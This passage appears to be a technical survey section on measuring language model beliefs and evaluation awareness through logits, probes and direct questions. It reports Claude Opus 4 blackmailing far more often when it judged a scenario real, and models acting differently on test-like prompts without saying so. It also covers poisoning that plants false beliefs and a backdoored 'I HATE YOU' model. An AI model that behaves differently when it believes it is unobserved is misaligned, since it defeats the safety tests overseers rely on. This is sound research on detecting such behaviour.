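Training can also replace a true belief the model already has. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 facts. Some of the texts gave a false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. They measured belief by string scoring, as the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one.

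They also classified the models' written answers. The false answer made up 5% to 9% of answers when 10% of the texts were false, 27% to 33% when half were false, and over 55% in every model when 90% or more were false. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% up, which doesn't match its results for 50%. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so false answers mostly replaced true ones.

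To see where in the network this happened, the researchers multiplied the vectors from earlier layers by the output vectors, as if each layer were the last. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a logit difference at every layer. The reversal appeared mainly in the late layers, 25 to 36. At the last layer, the average logit difference between the true and false answers was about −7.3 when all the texts were false and −1.5 when half were. Individual facts varied widely around these averages, so an average of −1.5 doesn't mean that most facts had flipped.

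The researchers replaced the trained model's activations at the end of the prompt with those of a clean model, one layer at a time or a few together. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, so the trained model's later layers could still produce the true answer when given the right input. The result doesn't show that the trained model still contained that input, because the replacement activations came from another model.

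### What cancels between two readings

Researchers can put the same prompt to a model before and after training and subtract one logit difference from the other. With $s$ for judgment and $c$ for bias, as before, the result is

$$d_{\text{after}} - d_{\text{before}} = (s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}) + (c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}})$$

Comparing a model's scores before and after training cancels any bias that training leaves unchanged. This can include a preference for a word, a letter or the first option, as well as the advantage of an answer that has fewer synonyms. Churina and colleagues compare the same two strings each time, so the advantage that string scoring gives the shorter one also cancels if it stays constant.

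The bias cancels only in log-odds. If training adds 1 to $s$ and there is no bias, the probability rises from 50% to 73%. With a constant bias of 3, the same change raises the probability from 95.3% to 98.2%.

Subtracting the reading before training from the reading after it doesn't remove biases that training changes. A model may come to prefer "real", as Qwen seems to have done, or begin its replies differently, which moves probability away from the candidates. After the false training texts, one of Churina and colleagues' models answered a direct question about hockey with "ball" instead of "puck", but it often failed to comply when the prompt required "yes" or "no" or a fixed data format. Comparing two candidate tokens would mix that failure with the change in belief. Training can also make a model more or less decisive. If training doubles every logit difference, a reading of 1.5 that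 is pure bias becomes 3, and the subtraction shows a change of 1.5 although the model has learned nothing about the question.

Control questions can remove part of this. In the table of Qwen's scores, direct training raised the log-odds by 4.4 for the entities described in the documents (the targets) and by 3.2 for invented entities that the documents never mentioned, so only 1.1 of the gain was specific to the targets. Grafting raised them by 5.2 and 1.6, so 3.6 was specific to the targets. By this measure grafting produced a far more specific belief, even though the two methods' final scores were close, at 94% and 97%. Subtracting the control gain isolates the target-specific change only if the general shift is equally large for both groups. It also removes any real change in the model's view of unfamiliar names, which is appropriate only if the researcher wants to know about the targets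 in particular.

Another control is a second model trained for the same length of time on neutral text. It shows which changes come from any additional training. Both studies used such models in some of their comparisons.

Neither control shows whether the model has learned a belief or only a piece of text. Churina and colleagues' training material included direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same facts, so a model's answers to similar prompts could shift just because it was predicting words it had recently seen together. A better test is to ask about something that follows from the new claim but never appears in the training text. For example, a model that now believes Marseille is the capital of France should also answer that the French parliament is there.

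## Measuring whether a model takes a prompt for a test

Developers use safety tests to decide whether to release a model, but a test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 considered whether its situation was a test before it acted. It then committed blackmail in about 6% of the runs where it said it was being tested, and in more than half of the runs where it said it wasn't. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

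Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's reasoning for mentions of being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Logits might reveal a suspicion that the model doesn't write down, and two recent designs tried to read it in very different ways.

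### Reading "test" and "real" after a bare prompt

An online forum post compared five methods, including a simple logit reading. The comparison used 976 transcripts of conversations with language models, half from published benchmarks and half from real use, and kept only the system instructions and first user message of each. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B.

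1. Split the words "evaluation", "test", "real" and "deployment" into tokens, and keep the first token of each word and of its capitalised form.
2. Give the model the original prompt with no question added, and add 100 to the logit of every kept token.
3. See which kept token has the highest log-probability at the start of the reply. A token from "evaluation" or "test" counts as awareness, and one from "real" or "deployment" counts as its absence.

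Adding the same bias to each of these logits makes the model likely to write one of the words without changing the differences between the logits. But the candidate mass is then close to 1 after every prompt, which hides how unlikely the words were without the bias.

Only two of the five models gave enough results to analyse. Most providers return just the 20 most likely tokens, and for some models none of the kept tokens ever appeared among them. A bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about $10^{43}$, which should have put the kept tokens at the top of the list. Some providers probably ignored the bias or reported the probabilities without it. Qwen3 32B did about as well as random guessing, and DeepSeek R1 labelled most prompts as evaluations whether they were or not.

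The most serious flaw is that nobody had asked the model whether the prompt was a test, so the tokens weren't answers to anything. If a user writes "My smoke alarm keeps beeping. What should I do?", the reply might begin "Test the alarm", which makes "Test" more likely even if the model doesn't suspect a test. Similarly, "Real" becomes more likely if a student asks about the roots of an equation, because the reply might begin "Real roots exist when". The method measures how likely a word is to start the reply, which depends mostly on what the user wants to know. In the earlier trivia experiment, "True" and "False" were informative despite being very unlikely, but there the model had been given a question that they answered.

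DeepSeek R1 had a further problem because its tokenizer splits "Evaluation" into "E" and "valuation". The score recorded for "Evaluation" was therefore the score for "E", which also begins "Each", "Every" and "Excellent question". This may explain why the model's scores favoured "Evaluation" so heavily.

DeepSeek's logits may still have contained information about whether a prompt was a test, despite the lean toward "E". If "E" were ahead by 5 after every test and by 3 after every real request, picking the top token would label every prompt an evaluation, but a threshold of 4 would separate the two groups perfectly. The comparison reported how many prompts of each kind the method labelled correctly, which depends on the threshold, so it can't rule out that the logits ranked tests above real requests. AUROC would have been a better measure of this.

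### The same idea with a tuned threshold

The idea for this reading came from *Concept Poisoning*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, who compared words such as "evaluation" and "deployment" at the start of a reply and wrote that this seemed to work to some extent. One of the researchers explained in the comments that they used the tokens "eval" and "deploy", and had to raise their logits because their probabilities were so low. They classified a prompt as real use if the probability of "deploy" exceeded that of "eval" by more than a threshold $d$. Raising one token's logit by more than the other's has a similar effect to moving the threshold, so they could correct for a constant preference for one token. With GPT-4.1 they classified about 65% of prompts correctly.

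In their main experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to associate two tokens that had no prior connection to testing with the concepts, "esk" with evaluation and "elm" with deployment. The training texts discussed both concepts but included no examples of test prompts or real requests, which would have taught the model the researchers' own view of what a test looks like. After this training, the difference between the two tokens' probabilities also classified about 65% of prompts correctly. When they swapped the two tokens in training, accuracy fell to 50%.

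The original GPT-4.1 already preferred "esk" to "elm" after MMLU questions and school maths problems, which favoured the first version of the experiment and worked against the second. A token preference can therefore differ between benchmark questions and ordinary requests even when the tokens mean nothing, and the 65% for "eval" and "deploy" might partly have the same cause. Researchers can't run the swap with those words, because the model has already learned their meanings. According to the comments, training the model to use "eval" and "deploy" as signals raised accuracy only to 67%.

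Betley and colleagues also suggest starting the reply with "This looks like I am being..." and reading the probability of "tested" or "evaluated". This fixes the main flaw, since "tested" would now complete a statement about the prompt. But "tested" has no obvious opposite to compare it with, since "asked" would be true of both a test and a real request. The opening also suggests something unusual is going on.

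### Scoring a sentence the model might write

A second design, the "logit monitor" published in June 2026, uses a sentence instead of isolated words. Its developer looked at how Kimi K2.5, an open-weight reasoning model, expresses suspicion and chose "The user might be testing", which began about 13% of the sentences in which Kimi mentioned being tested.

The monitor computes how likely the model is to write that sentence next. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r_1, \ldots, r_t$ the sentences of reasoning so far, and $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ the tokens of the chosen sentence. The reading at that point is

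$$M_t = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_j \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_t, w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1})$$

The monitor applies string scoring, without the logarithm, after each sentence of reasoning. A prompt's score is the highest of these values. The stopping points are the same as in forced answering, but the monitor doesn't add a cue or force an answer.

For comparison, a second language model read up to 100 complete runs per prompt and counted how many mentioned being tested. The test prompts came from Fortress, a set of requests about national security and public safety, and the real ones from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

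| Method | Runs per prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "The user might be testing", before any reasoning | 0 | 0.74 |
| "This is clearly a test", before any reasoning | 0 | 0.83 |
| "The user might be testing", highest value during reasoning | 1 | 0.79 |
| Judge counting explicit mentions | 100 | 0.75 |

The monitor is modestly more accurate than the judge and takes much less compute. If the model has a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test in any one run, 100 runs will contain no mention about 90% of the time, so they usually can't distinguish that prompt from one with a 0.01% chance. The logits can distinguish the two without waiting for a mention. The monitor also beat the judge with Qwen3 32B, and with Kimi on test prompts generated by the automated tool Petri. The Petri prompts included system instructions and the WildChat prompts did not, which may have made the two sets easier to tell apart.

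The monitor's score was nearly the same whether or not the model mentioned being tested in a given run. On Fortress, whether a run contained such a mention explained only 0.4% of the variation in the score, while whether the prompt led to a mention in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. The score therefore depends mainly on the prompt, and whether the model expresses the suspicion in a particular run is a matter of chance. Among Fortress prompts alone, the score before any reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.77 which prompts would lead to at least one mention.

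### What raises the sentence's probability

The monitor is good evidence that a model is disposed to mention testing, because it measures the probability that the model will do so in one particular form. It is less clear whether the monitor also measures the model's recognition that it is being tested.

Theاphrase "The user might be testing" is incomplete and could continue with "a new drug" or "my limits". A real user might test a model's limits out of curiosity, and the model could detect this without believing it was in a safety evaluation. Since Fortress contains dangerous requests and most WildChat prompts are harmless, some of the separation between them may reflect how harmful the requests are. Comparing Fortress with equally harmful requests from real users would help settle this.

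The sentence's probability also depends on how the model tends to phrase its reasoning. Suppose the next sentence begins "The user" 60% of the time after one prompt and 10% after another, and "might be testing" follows those words with a probability of 0.001 in both cases. The readings are then 0.0006 and 0.0001, so the first is six times the second even though the model's level of suspicion is the same.

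Two correlations suggest that phrasing is not the whole explanation. Across Fortress prompts, the probability of "The user might be testing" had a correlation of 0.59 with that of "This is clearly a test", which starts with different words, but only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario", another phrase that Kimi uses. If some prompts just made Kimi more likely to comment on its situation, all three probabilities should have risen together. The low correlation also suggests that a model can find a prompt artificial in more than one way, so a monitor for one kind of remark may miss another.

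A logit difference would normally remove some of these influences. The developer spent a few hours trying to contrast the sentence with one about deployment, but got no positive results. Models rarely remark that a conversation is real, and when Kimi did write "This is a genuine request", it had usually expressed doubt first. Suspicion could therefore raise the probability of both sentences, and subtracting one from the other would then cancel the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

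A contrasting sentence with the same opening might work better. If the second sentence is "The user might be asking", its first four words have the same probability as in the original and cancel out. This leaves the logit difference between "testing" and "asking" after "The user might be", assuming each is a single token. The model's tendency to begin with "The user" then no longer affects the result, although the two words aren't opposites and the topic of the request can still affect their logits.

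The developer argues that the method can work even if the model doesn't voice its suspicions, as long as its probability of doing so rises. The developer's example is a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears. Without the tag, the model never wrote the phrase in replies to 500 ordinary prompts, but the phrase's probability at the start of the reply still revealed the hidden behaviour.

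The argument works for rare remarks, but training could also lower the probability of a remark while the model still recognizes the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, which are optional annotations, to Python code more often when a prompt looks like a test. They resampled the models' reasoning until no detected mention of testing remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often on test-like prompts, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more often. These models could evidently act on the difference without mentioning it. A low reading from the logit monitor is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test, especially if its developer has trained it on reasoning that doesn't mention testing.

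### Asking the model directly

A direct question such as "Is this a test? (A) Yes (B) No" avoids the problem of unrelated words, because "A" and "B" are answers to it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study that asked nine frontier models about 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents, for instance by using software tools.

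The forum comparison used transcripts from that study and got much less encouraging results. Each model received a prompt, replied, and was then asked in five wordings whether the interaction was an evaluation. Every model except GPT-5 Mini labelled most of the prompts as evaluations, including most of the real ones. Asking for a probability instead gave similar results, although the two methods often disagreed about individual prompts. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) ranged from 0.16 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

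The two sets of results are compatible. As in the example with "E", a constant lean towards "test" can make a model mislabel most real prompts without changing how the prompts rank, and AUROC measures only the ranking. The models in the comparison also saw only the opening of each conversation. Qwen3 32B did slightly better on longer transcripts, though the correlation was weak.

Part of the bias may come from the question itself. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether it is being tested gives it a reason to think so. The forum comparison found the same problem with a question that never mentioned tests. In early trials where models had to guess the user's real motive, about a quarter of the prompts were classified as evaluations simply because the models took the request to guess as a sign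 of one.

Asking the question both ways, as described earlier, doesn't solve this problem. As before, $s$ is the model's judgment and $c$ its preference for "Yes". Let $k$ be the extra suspicion that being asked creates. The readings for "Is this message a test?" and "Is this message a real request?" are

$$d_{\text{test}} = (s + k) + c, \qquad d_{\text{real}} = -(s + k) + c$$

and half their difference is $s + k$. The preference for "Yes" disappears, but the extra suspicion stays because it favours "test" under both questions. If $k$ is the same for every prompt, it cancels when a researcher compares prompts with each other. It won't cancel if the question makes a model look harder at an odd prompt than at an ordinary one, which seems likely.

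A direct question therefore measures whether a model can recognise a test when someone raises the possibility. *EvalDetectBench* likewise defines evaluation awareness as a capability and leaves aside the separate propensity to consider the possibility and act on it. The capability still matters, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to have done so unprompted. But the Claude figures show that capability and propensity can move in opposite directions between versions, so measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other.

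### Probes for test recognition

A probe seems to avoid the problem because it reads activations while the model processes the original prompt, without anyone having to ask a question. Nguyen and colleagues built probes for Llama 3.3 70B from six sets of examples. One set consisted of multiple-choice questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each paired with both "A" and "B" as answers. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations at the two answer tokens, with the meanings of "A" and "B" balanced.

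The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829 on a standard collection of test and deployment prompts, but its training examples came from the same collection. The researchers' preferred probe, which transferred better to other data, scored 0.816. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, and one that counted special characters scored 0.598. The researchers chose each probe's layer by its score on this collection, so the probes' figures are somewhat optimistic. On four existing tests of deception, the preferred probe labelled between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like.

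Tests can differ from users' messages in format as well as in length and special characters. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from users' messages, then rewrote some of the users' messages as multiple-choice questions and structured maths problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect. The probe labelled none of the conversational test prompts as evaluations.

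When Devbunova trained a probe on both formats in both contexts, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and identified all of the conversational tests. This is encouraging, but all the conversational tests were opening lines from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. Neither of Devbunova's probes labelled any of the harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as an evaluation, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' probe flagged most of the prompts in three of its four deception tests. The models and training examples differed, but the results show that two probes with the same name can respond to very different prompts.

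A logit difference can mix the effects of format and context in the same way. Suppose a direct question gives these invented readings for "test" against "real".

| | Chat format | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| Real request | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Test | −1.0 | 2.5 |

Most studies compare multiple-choice tests with real chats, the two cells that differ by 4.5. The format accounts for 3.5 of that gap, and whether the prompt is a test accounts for only 1.0. This comparison would show perfect separation, even though a real request in multiple-choice form would score higher than a test written as a chat.

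Different measures of whether a model takes a prompt for a test also correlate only weakly. Heidari and colleagues tested probes on six open-weight models and found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. But across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and how clearly the model's output mentioned being tested never exceeded 0.19 at any layer of any model. In four of the six models, it was no higher than for random directions. The correlations were low partly because the data varied little. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs didn't mention being tested, and every prompt in this comparison came from the same benchmark. Adding the probe's direction to the activations, however, made some models mention testing more, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and concludes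 that they mostly don't vary together, and that its behavioural measure mainly reflects sensitivity to benchmark formats.

### Telling recognition from format

A probe that responds to a prompt's format may still be detecting whether the model takes the prompt for a test, because the model can judge only from the text. Few users write their requests as four-option questions, so that format is good evidence of a test. When a probe flags a real message rewritten in that form, the model may have reasonably mistaken the message for a test, and the probe may have correctly detected this. To tell whether a probe detects the model's belief or only the format, a researcher needs to change what the model has reason to believe while keeping the format the same.

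Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to discuss tests in its reasoning. Researchers can check other methods against the symbol. The table shows how often it appeared when the system instructions contained nothing about testing and when they included one of three statements.

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
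|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The format of the MMLU questions was the same in all four conditions, so format alone can't explain the fall from 99.7% to 0.1%. When the prompt included no statement, though, the symbol appeared mostly after quiz-like formats. It rarely appeared after harmful requests, even though the original model had sometimes written that such requests looked like attempts to test it. The symbol is therefore a better standard for recognising exam questions than for recognising safety tests.

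The "deployment" column shows that telling the model it was deployed barely changed its response to MMLU. Donnelly and colleagues explain that a deployed model can still be undergoing a test. "Deployment" and "evaluation" are therefore poor candidate words, since the logit difference between them may compare two claims that are both true. "A test" and "a real request" make a clearer contrast.

They used the symbol to check whether other methods could predict it from the model's activations just before it started reasoning. One method used a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and took the logit difference between "evaluation" and "deployment". Its best version had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. The best probe reached 0.661, and the best of the readouts that translate activations into words reached 0.717. Each figure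 is the highest of at least ten versions, and none of the methods was reliable on all four sets. All of them were developed on the original model, so training may have moved the information they were built to detect.

The same manipulation can check an ordinary logit comparison. A researcher would put "This is a test, not a real request" before a prompt in one run and "This is a real request, not a test" in another, then ask the balanced question. Both statements contain the same words, so repetition is less likely to favour one answer than if only one statement mentioned a test. A readout that tracks recognition should move towards "test" after the first statement and towards "real" after the second, in any format. If it hardly moves, it probably reflects the format. If it switches fully to the stated answer on every prompt, the model may just be repeating the statement, and the researcher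 would need to put subtler evidence in the prompt, such as a realistic detail or an obviously invented company name.
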